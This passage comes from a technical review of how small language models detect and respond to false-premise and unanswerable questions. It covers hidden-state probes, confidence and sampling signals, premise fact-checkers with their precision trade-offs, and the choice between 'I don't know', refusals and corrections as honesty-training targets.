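| Hidden state predicts correctness | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state predicts answerability | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

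Confidence is a decent guide to whether an answer is right but a poor guide to whether the question has one. Gemma 2 2B's standardized confidence averaged 0.77 on correct-answerable questions, −0.23 on wrong-answerable ones and −0.05 on unanswerable ones, so a labeler who looked only at low confidence could not tell the last two groups apart. The hidden-state score for answerability averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 on the same three groups, which placed the wrong-answerable questions with the correct-answerable ones.

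This grouping reflects something in the activations and is not just a product of the training labels, which treated both answerable groups as one. Wagner retrained the probe without the answerable questions that the models got wrong, and it still separated those questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. The correctness figures are less certain because the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, which left few correct answers to test on.

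Wagner also combined the two signals by letting a model answer only if its confidence and its answerability score were each above a set threshold. The thresholds had to limit the model to answering at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of the questions it would get wrong. With Llama-3.1-8B, this rule kept 12 of the 16 correct answers in the test set, compared with 5 for confidence alone. A trained combination of the two signals kept 13. Using both signals clearly helped, but 16 answers are too few to show which way of combining them is better.

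### What the wording gives away

Much of the 0.99 AUROC may come from SelfAware itself, so it may not solve the labeling problem. The dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different vocabulary. Wagner trained a classifier on only the words in each question, and it reached 0.87. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that a question sounds philosophical.

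In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) uses this comparison as the main test of a probe, crediting it only for its improvement over the best prediction from the question. On 784 factual questions, a probe for whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly beat that baseline by 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise. A probe for whether the model would refuse or make something up beat its baseline by 7.4 points. But all 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all the post-cutoff questions name a year.

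Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. Its correctness probe beat the baseline by 21 to 25 points on two other trivia datasets. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions the model answered confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on the other two model families describe no such step. Honesty data may therefore make a model's knowledge easier to read from its hidden states, but the three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests this.

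Wagner's transfer tests indicate how much of the answerability signal is independent of wording. A probe trained on SelfAware with Gemma 2 2B scored 0.76 on ordinary factual questions about invented and real countries, which share little vocabulary with SelfAware's philosophical questions. A probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Both scores are well above chance, so the hidden state carries some general information about answerability, but much less than the headline figure of 0.98 implies.

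### False premises from real users

CREPE is a harder and more relevant test. Its sound and unsound questions come from the same forum, so they read much more alike. Wagner used 500 of each and added a premise check by asking the model, "Does the following question rest on a false or mistaken premise?" The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models.

| Signal | SelfAware: unanswerable questions | CREPE: false premises |
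|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(IK), by asking the model | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Premise check | Not reported | 0.43–0.67 |
| Wording of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden states, difference of averages | Not reported | 0.74–0.78 |
| Hidden-state probe trained on SelfAware | Not applicable | 0.65–0.70 |

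The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Asking them directly whether a question had a false premise helped only a little. Qwen2.5-3B did worse than chance on this check because it labeled nearly every question sound. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of 0.93 that there was no false premise when the question was sound, and 0.84 when it was not.

These results are compatible with the evidence that models usually reject false claims when asked about them. A premise question states the claim to be judged, whereas in the premise check the model must first find the doubtful assumption. A model could therefore fail the check and still answer "No" to the premise question. Wagner did not ask premise questions, so the study doesn't show how many of the failures came from missing knowledge. Small models may not know the facts behind many of CREPE's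 corrections, and no probe can recover a fact that the model never learned.

The internal signals did best, but with an AUROC of 0.78, they still rate a random sound question as more suspect than a random false-premise question 22% of the time. On four of the five models, Wagner could set a threshold that kept the rate of answered false-premise questions below 15%, with a statistical guarantee. At that threshold, the models answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the test set.

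CREPE's ambiguous labels also limit how well any signal can score, and some of the probe's apparent errors probably reflect debatable annotations. Similarly, Lavi and colleagues judged that 26 of 100 misclassified examples from their passage datasets had the wrong label.

### Why confidence can flag an invented country

In one of Wagner's tests, confidence did separate questions about invented countries from questions about real ones, with an AUROC of 0.90. Wagner's explanation is that the model is less confident about names it recognizes as fictional.

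Research on refusals suggests how this could happen. Kazei cites work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features inside Gemma 2 that respond to familiar entities and suppress refusals. An invented country presumably would not activate these features, so the model would be more likely to refuse or hedge. The model also has no stored capital or currency for such a country, so it would spread its probability over many guesses. Both effects would lower its confidence in any one answer.

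In the Zuckerberg question, both names are familiar and each is strongly associated with a founding date, so neither would lower the model's confidence. A developer who tested a confidence filter on imaginary countries could wrongly conclude that it catches false premises in general, when it mainly catches unfamiliar names. The 0.90 also comes from a single 2B model and from comparing imaginary countries with prominent real ones, which maximizes the difference in familiarity.

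### Whether the information is really hidden

The gap between confidence and hidden states may partly reflect a poor choice of output measure. Answer-confidence records how probable the chosen answer is, but not how close the model came to declining. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compare the two directly at the first word of the reply:

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token.

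A positive margin means that the model favors answering. Across ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three benchmarks, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. The margin was lower on average for unanswerable questions, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* did not include CREPE, and its measure would need to change to handle false premises. Nguyen and colleagues count openings such as "Unsure" as abstaining and everything else, including "No", as answering, so a reply that began "No, Zuckerberg started Facebook" would count as answering.

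*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At the largest size, probes scored 0.989, only slightly higher than the 0.980 for a ranking based on the model's output margins. The model's written answers did much worse, partly because 113 of 1,200 free-form responses contained neither of the expected answer words. Most of the knowledge was present in the output probabilities and was lost only in the written answers. If the same is true of false premises, a better question or answer format might recover much of what the probe finds. However, Wagner's weak results for the premise check suggest that the right question is not obvious.

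A hidden state may also contain the correction itself. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a test of Minerva-7B on 25 facts, each paired with a falsehood presented in five ways. The model was misled on 18 of the facts when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, but on only 3 under another framing. Across all five framings, the model gave 29 wrong answers. In 25 of these, the researchers found the true answer among the ten highest-ranked words in the model's middle layers, though it ranked first in only 5. They knew which word to look for, which a labeler without a reference would not.

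### Telling a model to check premises

Wagner tested whether detection improves behavior with an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, using 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE that were not in the probe's training data. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. With a second prompt, which instructed it to point out any false assumption instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false-premise questions but also 57% of the sound ones. One of these mistaken challenges was that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

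The instruction made the model object more often but did not make it much better at choosing which questions to object to. Wagner then used the probe to decide which questions got the second prompt. The table shows the results when 35% of questions got that prompt, selected either by the probe or at random.

| Which questions got the checking prompt | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound premises challenged | Qwen2.5-7B: false | Qwen2.5-7B: sound |
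|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% most suspect by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The comparison with random choice shows that the probe did more than reduce how often the model checked. Wagner describes the improvement as roughly a tripling of precision, which seems too generous. With equal numbers of sound and unsound questions, the share of Llama's challenges aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%. The model also missed more of the false premises, 58% instead of 26%.

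A challenge to a false premise can still contain the wrong correction. Wagner automatically checked whether the model's replies agreed with CREPE's stored corrections and presuppositions. When Llama received the checking prompt with every question, 53% of its explicit challenges to false premises passed. When less explicit replies are also counted, 47% of all false-premise questions received a validated correction, compared with 61% for Qwen2.5-7B. The check missed some good paraphrases, so the true figures may be higher. If the 53% rate also held when the probe determined which questions got the prompt, about 22% of false-premise questions would get an explicit, validated correction from Llama.

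Wang and colleagues report the same kind of trade-off for methods that look for false presuppositions, which lowered accuracy on questions with true premises.

### From abstention to labels

Wagner studied when a model should abstain, so any conclusion about labeling is an inference. The most direct one is that a pipeline should not use answer-confidence to find false-premise questions. If confidence ranks CREPE's sound and unsound questions almost at random, similar shares of both will fall above any threshold. Many false-premise questions would then be labeled known because the model answers them fluently.

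A hidden-state probe is more useful, though too inaccurate to assign labels alone. It would discard at least three quarters of the sound questions if used as a filter at Wagner's guaranteed threshold. A developer could instead use its scores to decide which questions to examine first. It would also make sense to label answerability separately from knowledge, since a signal that predicts one often predicts the other poorly.

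These inferences come from tests on small models, and Wagner does not claim that the pattern holds at 70 billion parameters or more. Larger models may be considerably better at judging their own questions. The tests were all in English and did not include semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning.

### Stated confidence and repeated answers in a deployed model

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an August 2026 audit of the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple offers to app developers, found that the model answered 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. It wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable control questions, so it was not generally reluctant to answer.

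Stated confidence was no more useful to a labeler than the probability of an answer. On ordinary factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 and hardly changed. It separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47.

Three other small models gave confident answers to far fewer of the false-premise questions: 26.4% for Gemma-3-4B, 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.3% for Ministral-3B. The researchers ran these models through an online service and Apple's model on a laptop, which could account for some of the difference. The scoring rule could too, because an invented answer with a stated confidence of 60 would not count as confident. The rates therefore reflect this set of questions and this rule more than how often small models accept false premises in general.

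Sampling worked much better than stated confidence. The researchers had Apple's model answer each question five times and abstain if its answers disagreed too much. On 76 of the false-premise questions, this cut confident wrong answers from 75.0% to 2.6%. On factual questions, the model answered only 28.2%, but the share of its answers that were correct rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. Disagreement seems to flag hard questions as well as ones with false premises, so it doesn't separate the two, as a labeler needs to. Like entropy, the check would also pass a wrong answer that the model gave every time.

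## Detecting and relabeling the items, and the cost of false alarms

A model's confidence and hidden states can suggest which questions to examine, but neither is enough to determine whether a premise is false. A developer has to state the premise and compare it with evidence. If this check were reliable, a pipeline could replace "known" and "unknown" with four labels that separate the truth of the premise from what the model knows. In recent tests, though, checkers have rejected many true premises along with the false ones.

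### Four labels instead of two

In 2021, Kim and colleagues proposed a system that would extract a question's presuppositions, verify each one and explain to the user if one failed. A labeling pipeline could borrow the extraction and verification, then test the model:

1. Extract the question's premises as separate statements.
2. Check each statement against evidence from outside the model.
3. If a premise is false, ask the model the premise question, in several wordings and with control questions.
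4. If every premise is true, ask the original question and grade the answer.

| Label | Premises | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| True premise, answer known | All true | Gives the correct answer |
| True premise, answer unknown | All true | Fails to give it |
| False premise, model can refute it | At least one false | Reliably rejects the premise when asked directly |
| False premise, model cannot refute it | At least one false | Accepts the premise, or guesses |

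For "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", the first step should produce "Someone started Google" and "Zuckerberg started Google". A company history that names Larry Page and Sergey Brin as the only founders supports the first statement and contradicts the second. The developer then asks the model whether Zuckerberg started Google. The guessing model in the invented example answers "No" every time, so if it also confirms that Page and Brin did, it gets the third label. Its six replies of "1998" never reach the grader, so it doesn't matter whether the stored gold answer is "1998", "2004" or a correction. A model that believes Zuckerberg founded Google gets the fourth label. The repaired question about Facebook passes the premise check and is graded as usual.

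The truth of a premise doesn't depend on the model, so developers can do the first two steps once and reuse the results, dating any premises whose truth may change. They have to repeat the other two steps for each model.

The evidence has to be independent of the model, because a model that checks its own premises will accept any falsehood it has learned as fact. The question would then go to the grader as sound, and the fourth label would hardly ever be used.

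### Finding the premises

Extracting presuppositions from questions used to be a serious obstacle. Kim and colleagues wrote rules that turned each trigger in a question into a statement. Of 162 statements from 53 questions, 82.7% were real presuppositions, 11% were ungrammatical, and the rest were grammatical but wrong. For example, the rules turned the phrase "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree.

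Language models are much better at this. In *PreWoMe*, GPT-4 extracted 395 statements from 150 questions, and 391 of them (99%) were things the question assumed. That figure doesn't show whether GPT-4 found every premise, and a pipeline that misses the one false premise will treat the question as sound. The unstated assumptions in CREPE, which often have no trigger word, would probably be the hardest to find.

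The GPT-4 figures also work out to about 2.6 premises per question. Each premise is another chance for the checker to reject a sound question by mistake.

### Why missing evidence is ambiguous

Kim and colleagues labeled 462 presuppositions according to whether a linked Wikipedia page supported them, then tested several automatic verifiers. The best was 79% accurate, compared with 78% for always choosing the more common label. The gap was wider on a measure that gave both labels equal weight (0.60 against 0.44).

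Those verifiers are old, but checkers still face one of the same difficulties. Texts rarely state what is not true. An encyclopedia is unlikely to mention that Zuckerberg did not start Google, so a checker has to infer it from a complete list of Google's founders. Many premises have no such list, so Kim and colleagues said only that they could not verify them, as with the flying squirrel.

A pipeline could allow a third verdict, "cannot verify", and use the false-premise labels only when evidence contradicts the premise. This would avoid some false alarms but leave many items without a label. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 used its own knowledge to reach a verdict on about half of the claims it checked and defaulted to "Not Enough Evidence" on the rest. The share of unresolved questions could be even higher, since a question with several premises is unresolved if any one of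 them is.

### Four benchmarks and a trade-off

Wang and colleagues tested how well existing methods handle false-premise and true-premise questions. They used CREPE, (QA)², the simpler questions from Syn-QA², and Cancer-Myth, a set of cancer questions that a language model wrote from common myths and that physicians verified. They left out FalseQA because it doesn't store its premises separately.

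They ran Gemini 3 Flash and four open models of around 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. The methods included:

- plain answering, with no mention of false premises
- instructions to look for errors before answering
- a yes-or-no question about whether the input contains a false assumption, followed by a reply that depends on the verdict
- automatically optimized prompts
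- premise extraction followed by fact-checking, including the *PreWoMe* method
- switching off the attention heads that Yuan and colleagues identified
- fine-tuning

Models worked with no outside evidence, with four retrieved passages or with all the passages available. Gemini could also search the web.

Gemini 3 Flash graded every reply from 1 to 5. On a false-premise question, a reply got 5 for correcting the error clearly and accurately and 1 for ignoring or reinforcing it. On a true-premise question, a reply got 5 for answering normally and 1 for claiming that the premise was false. The table shows how often Gemini's own replies scored 5 on Cancer-Myth without outside evidence. The last column gives the average score if 13% of questions had a false premise, calculated from the published score distributions.

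| Method | Full marks, false-premise questions | Full marks, true-premise questions | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29% | 100% | 4.63 |
| Prompt optimized on both kinds of question | 50% | 96% | 4.65 |
| Extract premises, then check each | 57% | 63% | 3.80 |
| *PreWoMe* | 87% | 55% | 3.75 |
| Prompt optimized on false-premise questions | 97% | 21% | 2.86 |
| Ask whether there is a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 1.66 |

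Wang and colleagues found that, across models and benchmarks, methods that caught more false premises generally also challenged more true ones. The loss on true-premise questions varied widely. On CREPE, Gemini got full marks on 95% of true-premise questions using *PreWoMe* without outside evidence, compared with 100% using plain answering. The share of false-premise questions on which it got full marks rose only from 70% to 71%.

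### The 13% estimate and the weighted score

To find a realistic mix of questions, Wang and colleagues sampled messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. One researcher labeled messages until there were 100 questions with a clearly true or clearly false premise, discarding messages in other languages and those that needed specialist knowledge to judge. About 13% had a false premise.

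This is a rough estimate. With 100 questions, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 8% to 21%. The two rounds of annotation disagreed on 15% of the questions, which is more than the share with false premises. Discarding questions that needed expertise may also have lowered the rate, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it could be higher in medicine and law.

They then combined the average scores for false-premise questions, *V*_F, and true-premise questions, *V*_T:

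weighted score = 0.13 *V*_F + 0.87 *V*_T.

They conclude that plain answering is the best method under this score and that asking whether there is a false assumption is the worst. The weights make this result hard to avoid. A method that loses one point on true-premise questions has to gain 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7 points, on false-premise questions to keep the same score. The scale only spans four points, so a method can't make up for losing more than about 0.6 points on true-premise questions.

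Plain answering's lead is also narrower than the conclusion suggests. On Cancer-Myth, the prompt that Wang and colleagues optimized on both kinds of question scored slightly higher than plain answering when Gemini had no outside evidence, and both methods averaged about 4.65 across all four evidence settings. The optimized prompt corrected many more false premises with little loss, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

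A more basic limitation is that the true-premise score rewards a reply for treating the question as normal, even if the answer is wrong, so plain answering is almost guaranteed a high score. The weighted score also counts an unnecessary challenge as heavily as an endorsed falsehood, which seems doubtful for questions about cancer treatment. It does show that frequent false challenges can outweigh the benefit of catching more false premises when most questions have true premises.

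### Checkers that reject true premises

Another part of the study, more useful for labeling, tests fact-checking alone. Wang and colleagues gave the checkers correctly extracted premises and asked them to label each one "true" or "false". The first column of the table below shows the share of false premises that a checker rejected, and the second shows the share of true premises it accepted.

| Checker and benchmark | False premises rejected | True premises accepted |
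|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, Cancer-Myth | 96% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search, Syn-QA² | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with no evidence, Syn-QA² | 92.3% | 26.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B with four passages, Cancer-Myth | 93% | 8.6% |

The high figures for false premises mean little by themselves, because a checker that always answered "false" would get 100%. On Cancer-Myth, OLMo rejected 93% of the false premises and 91% of the true ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them.

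Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject premises they cannot verify. This fits the results for Syn-QA², whose premises come from Wikidata and are often obscure. The instructions may also contribute, because they offered no third verdict. But if lack of evidence were the whole explanation, web search should have helped on Cancer-Myth. Instead, Gemini accepted slightly more true premises without search (33%) than with it (31%). Asking Gemini to reason first reduced the 31% to 21%.

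Some of the false alarms on Cancer-Myth may reflect how the researchers wrote the premises. In one question, a man says that his pregnant wife's oncologist strongly recommended ending the pregnancy because of her breast cancer. The extracted premise is that terminating a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. This is questionable as a general statement, even if the oncologist gave that advice to this patient, so a checker that sees only the extracted premise could reasonably reject it. Pipelines therefore need to keep the context that a premise depends on.

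Not all models lean toward rejection. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT and GLM models judged true claims more accurately than false ones. The researchers had expected this because true claims are more likely to appear in training data. Which way a model leans seems to depend on the claims, the model and the instructions, so a developer has to measure both error rates on questions like those in the pool.

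Overall accuracy can hide either kind of error. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025), which checks premises by retrieving evidence, reports that one setup was 91% accurate but caught only 38% of false premises. If 13% of premises were false, a checker that accepted everything would be 87% accurate.

### How many flagged premises are really false

A developer who acts on a checker's verdicts needs to know its precision, the share of flagged premises that are really false. This depends on the base rate *b*, the share *c* of false premises that the checker catches, and the share *f* of true premises that it rejects by mistake:

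precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose Gemini with web search checks 1,000 premises about cancer and 130 are false. If it performs as it did on Cancer-Myth, it rejects about 125 of the false premises, but also about 600 (69%) of the 870 true ones. Only about 17% of the 725 premises it rejects are false.

At its Syn-QA² rates, Gemini would flag about 122 of the 130 false premises, but also 206 true ones, for a precision of 37%. For half of its flags to be right, it would have to accept about 86% of true premises instead of three quarters.

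| Share of premises that are false | Precision at Cancer-Myth rates | Precision at Syn-QA² rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 17% |
| 13% | 17% | 37% |
| 25% | 32% | 57% |
| 50%, as in a balanced benchmark | 58% | 80% |

A checker that looks useful on a balanced benchmark can therefore be much less useful on ordinary questions. Cancer-Myth also covers a specialist domain, so its rates may not apply to general trivia, and the 13% comes from a different population of questions.

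These calculations treat each question as if it had one premise. Suppose every question has three, that one of them is false in 13% of questions, and that the checker's errors are independent. At the Syn-QA² rates, a sound question passes only if the checker accepts all three premises, which happens about 44% of the time (0.763³). The checker would flag 96% of false-premise questions and 56% of sound ones, so precision would fall from 37% to about 21%. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but extracting more premises without improving the checker will generally produce more false alarms.

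*PreWoMe* reports a better result for whole questions. Its feedback step reported a false premise in 74.4% of the false-premise questions and 6.6% of the normal ones, which would mean a precision of about 63% at a 13% base rate. However, biomedical experts wrote the normal questions, while the false-premise questions were search queries, so the two sets may have been easier for GPT-4 to separate than the mixture in a real pool.

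### What to do with flagged questions

Suppose 1,300 of 10,000 questions have false premises. If the Syn-QA² rates held for whole questions, the checker would flag about 1,220 of the 1,300, miss about 80, and wrongly flag about 2,060 sound questions.

**Dropping everything flagged** takes little effort and removes nearly all the false-premise questions, but it also removes 24% of the sound ones, or 69% at the Cancer-Myth rates. If checkers tend to reject what they can't verify, the lost questions will mostly be about obscure facts, where a model most needs practice saying "I don't know". The pipeline also loses every example it could have used to teach premise correction.

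**Human review** would recover many of these questions, and reviewers would have to read about 3,280 questions instead of 10,000. But people disagree about premises. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between two of them was 0.586 when judging whether a failed presupposition explained why a question was unanswerable, and 0.658 when judging whether a page supported a premise. They settled disagreements on the second task by discussion, which takes more time. Medical questions need expert reviewers. Reviewing only flagged questions would also leave the 80 missed ones undetected, so it makes sense to check a random sample of the unflagged questions.

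Keeping flagged questions as a separate class preserves the most information, but without review, about 63% of the class would be sound questions. A pipeline that wrote a correction for every question in the class would mostly challenge true premises. Asking the model whether a premise is true offers limited protection, because a model that tends to deny claims will also reject true ones.

A separate class for false-premise questions also needs sound questions on the same subjects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on false-premise questions from Cancer-Myth, with general science questions as the sound examples. Without outside evidence, the model earned full marks on 62% of false-premise questions, up from 1%, but it wrongly challenged every sound question about cancer. It may have learned to object whenever a question mentioned cancer. The same training method on CREPE, where false-premise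 and sound questions come from one forum, caused few false challenges but did not make the model better at correcting false premises.

**Cleaning the labels with internal signals** avoids fact-checking. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly and train a hidden-state probe to predict the result. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions. For each new question, they compute its distance from the boundary,

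*d* = |*w* · *h* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖,

where *w* · *h* + *b* is the usual probe score and ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. They keep the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary and discard the rest as too ambiguous. The model then trains on the correct answer for questions on the known side and "I don't know" for those on the unknown side.

This improved ordinary honesty training. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 on a measure that combines answering known questions with declining unknown ones, compared with 75.0 with R-Tuning. Training on the quarter of examples nearest the boundary gave 73.2, which supports the idea that those labels are noisier.

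The method did little to increase abstention on false-premise questions. On FalseQA, Qwen3-8B abstained on 67.5% of questions after R-Tuning and on 67.6% or 70.5% after cleaning, depending on which hidden state the probe used. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 91.8% after R-Tuning and 92.4% or 90.6% after cleaning. Cleaning helped much more with questions about invented entities, where Qwen's abstention rate rose from 78.2% to about 94%. An and colleagues suggest that familiar names give models false confidence. Their test also counts a reply as an abstention only if it contains "I don't know", so a reply that properly corrects a FalseQA premise would usually count as a failure.

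The probe learns to predict whether the model answers questions correctly, not whether their premises are sound. If the gold answer to the Zuckerberg question is "1998" and the model gives that date confidently, the question could fall far inside the known region and remain in the cleaned data with its error. If it falls far inside the unknown region, the model trains on "I don't know" as the answer. The pipeline also discards three quarters of its questions, including many sound ones.

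A probe for answerability, like the one Wagner used to decide when a model should check premises, seems better suited to choosing which questions to check first. If 25% of the questions it selected had false premises, instead of 13%, precision at the Syn-QA² rates would rise from 37% to 57%. Any false-premise questions it didn't select would keep their original labels.

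## Premise correction as a training target

After a developer has found a false-premise question and tested what the model knows about it, someone still has to write the reply the model will train on. The best reply depends on whether the model can refute the premise.

### Four possible replies

| Target | Reply to "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" | What the model needs to know |
|---|---|---|
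| Refusal | "I can't answer that question." | Nothing |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know." | Nothing |
| Correction | "Zuckerberg did not start Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin did." | Who founded Google |
| Correction and repaired answer | "Zuckerberg did not start Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin did. He started Facebook, in 2004." | Who founded Google, what Zuckerberg founded, and when |

A refusal is the easiest target to write, because the same sentence works for every question. It states nothing false, but the user can't tell whether the model refused because it lacks the date, because the subject is off limits or because the question contains a mistake. Like "I don't know", a refusal leaves the premise unchallenged.

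The fourth target corrects the mistake and also answers the question the user may have meant to ask. The extra answer is useful if the repair is right, but the user may have wanted Google's date instead. The model also has to know each added fact and could get it wrong. Some questions, such as FalseQA's "How to sit down while walking?", have no obvious repair.

The plain correction therefore seems the best default. A developer could add the answer to the repaired question if the repair is clear and the model answers that question correctly, which an ordinary labeling pipeline can test.

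### If the model can refute the premise

The argument against "I don't know" runs as follows:

1. The developer asks the model whether Zuckerberg started Google, along with control questions, and the model reliably says that he did not.
2. If he did not start Google, there is no date on which he did. The model therefore has what it needs to reject the question.
3. "I don't know", as a reply to a question about when something happened, implies that it happened and that the model lacks the date.
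4. The reply therefore reports a gap in the model's knowledge that does not exist, and it leaves out the relevant fact that the model does have.

Using "I don't know" as the target for false-premise questions trains the model to misreport its own knowledge. This conflicts with the wider meaning of honesty in Yang and colleagues' glossary, which requires a model's output to match what it knows.

"I don't know" can mislead even if it is literally true, in that the model has no date to give. Suppose a visitor asks a librarian which floor the rare manuscripts are on, and the librarian knows that the library has none. If the librarian answered "I don't know," the visitor would go and search the building.

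A better objection to training on corrections is that "I don't know" is a safer target when the labels may be wrong. If a checker has mistakenly flagged a true premise, a correction would train the model to deny a fact, while "I don't know" would only teach it to withhold an answer. Current checkers often reject true premises, so this is a good reason not to write corrections for unreviewed flags. It does not justify "I don't know" when a reviewer has confirmed that the premise is false and the model can refute it.

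### If the model cannot refute the premise

Suppose a small model has never learned who founded Google and guesses when asked whether Zuckerberg did. The correction is still true and useful to the user, but training on it teaches the model to assert that Page and Brin founded Google, which nothing it has learned supports. This is training on an unknown fact, and it carries the risks to the model's other answers that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

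It also teaches the model to deny a premise confidently without grounds, which it could then do with any unfamiliar question, even though the premise may be true. Models already do this easily. When Wagner told Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it challenged 57% of the questions that had none.

A more honest target would be "I can't confirm that Zuckerberg started Google, so I can't give you a date." This accurately describes what the model knows and points the user to the doubtful assumption. It is less helpful than a correction because the user has to look up the answer, but it does not require the model to state anything it has not learned.

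The reply "I can't confirm" also has to be the training target for some questions with true premises. A model that doesn't know who founded Google can't confirm that Page and Brin did, so it should give the same reply to "When did Larry Page and Sergey Brin start Google?" If a developer used that reply only for false premises, the choice of target would depend on facts that the developer knows and the model does not. Training would then push the model to separate questions it has no means of separating, and it would probably learn to rely on superficial features of the wording.

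Most questions have true premises, so a model that gave the reply consistently would mostly express doubt about true things. This could become tiresome, though doubting a true premise is less harmful than denying it.

"I can't confirm" also doesn't suit a model that consistently answers "Yes" when asked whether Zuckerberg started Google. The model has a false belief, so expressing doubt would misrepresent that belief, correcting the premise would contradict it, and accepting the premise would repeat the error. The developer could leave the question out of the honesty data and fix the belief another way. *Stick to What You Know* points out that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn one reliably, and considers further pretraining or retrieved documents better suited.

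### FalseQA's training experiments

In 2023, Hu and colleagues trained models to correct false premises, using FalseQA's questions and matching questions with true premises. The models are now old, but the results show a problem that anyone building a similar training set would have to solve.

The FalseQA paper trained each model to begin its reply with a tag, either "tricky question" or "true question", and then give the annotator's explanation or answer. The tag is much shorter than the text that follows, so it would have had little influence on training, and the paper therefore added a separate penalty for getting it wrong. A second version also used data replay, which is meant to stop a model from forgetting how to answer normal questions. For every batch from FalseQA, it added one batch of ordinary science questions from the ARC-DA dataset.

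The table gives the results for MACAW-11B, the largest model they trained. The third column is calculated from the published recall and accuracy.

| Training data | False-premise questions rejected | True-premise twins wrongly rejected | Ordinary questions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 1% | 0% |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 23% | 23.9% |
| 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 72.1% | 16% | 1.8% |
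| All 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 15% | 12.6% |
| All 1,187 pairs and ordinary questions | 85.6% | 12% | 1.4% |

Training on 256 pairs raised recall, the share of false-premise questions that the model rejected, from 8.7% to 81.3%. The two figures are not quite comparable. The untrained model did not produce tags, so the researchers read its answers to 100 question pairs and looked for any rebuttal. After training, they counted every reply tagged "tricky question" as a rejection, whatever explanation followed.

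They scored the explanations separately with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference in the same order. The score rose from 7.2 to 38.4 out of 100 with 256 pairs, and to 42.0 with the full set. The wording of the explanations became more like the annotators', but the score doesn't measure how many explanations were correct.

The same training made the model much worse at ordinary questions. It wrongly rejected 23.9% of them, though this varied widely between the three training runs, and a word-overlap score for its answers fell from 55.0 to 23.9. Mixing in ordinary questions cut wrong rejections to 1.8%, but the answer score only recovered to 30.4, and recall dropped to 72.1%. Training on the full set with ordinary questions was a better compromise, with 85.6% recall, 1.4% wrong rejections and an answer score of 49.1.

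Hu and colleagues report that before training, MACAW answered "Yes" when asked whether tigers lay eggs. The trained version replied, "Tigers are carnivores and do not lay eggs." The conclusion is right, but being carnivores isn't a reason for it, since crocodiles are carnivores that lay eggs. Training may have helped the model use a fact it had already stored, or it may have taught the model to deny premises even when it can't refute them, which happened to give the right answer here. The researchers did not sort their training questions by what the model knew, so the example fits both explanations.

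### Why twins and ordinary questions are both needed

If a training set contained only false-premise questions, a model could do well by objecting to everything. Adding ordinary questions prevents this, but false-premise questions about tigers' eggs or software by Edison sound odd, so the model could still learn to object to anything odd.

Pairing each false-premise question with a similar sound one makes that shortcut less useful, because the model usually has to check the premise to tell the two apart. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model without such pairs in its training data, and it challenged every sound question about cancer.

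Twins alone are not enough either. In a set made only of pairs, half the questions have a false premise, and none resemble the plain questions people usually ask. A model trained on this set would learn to expect false premises far too often, which probably explains much of the 23.9% rate of wrong rejections.

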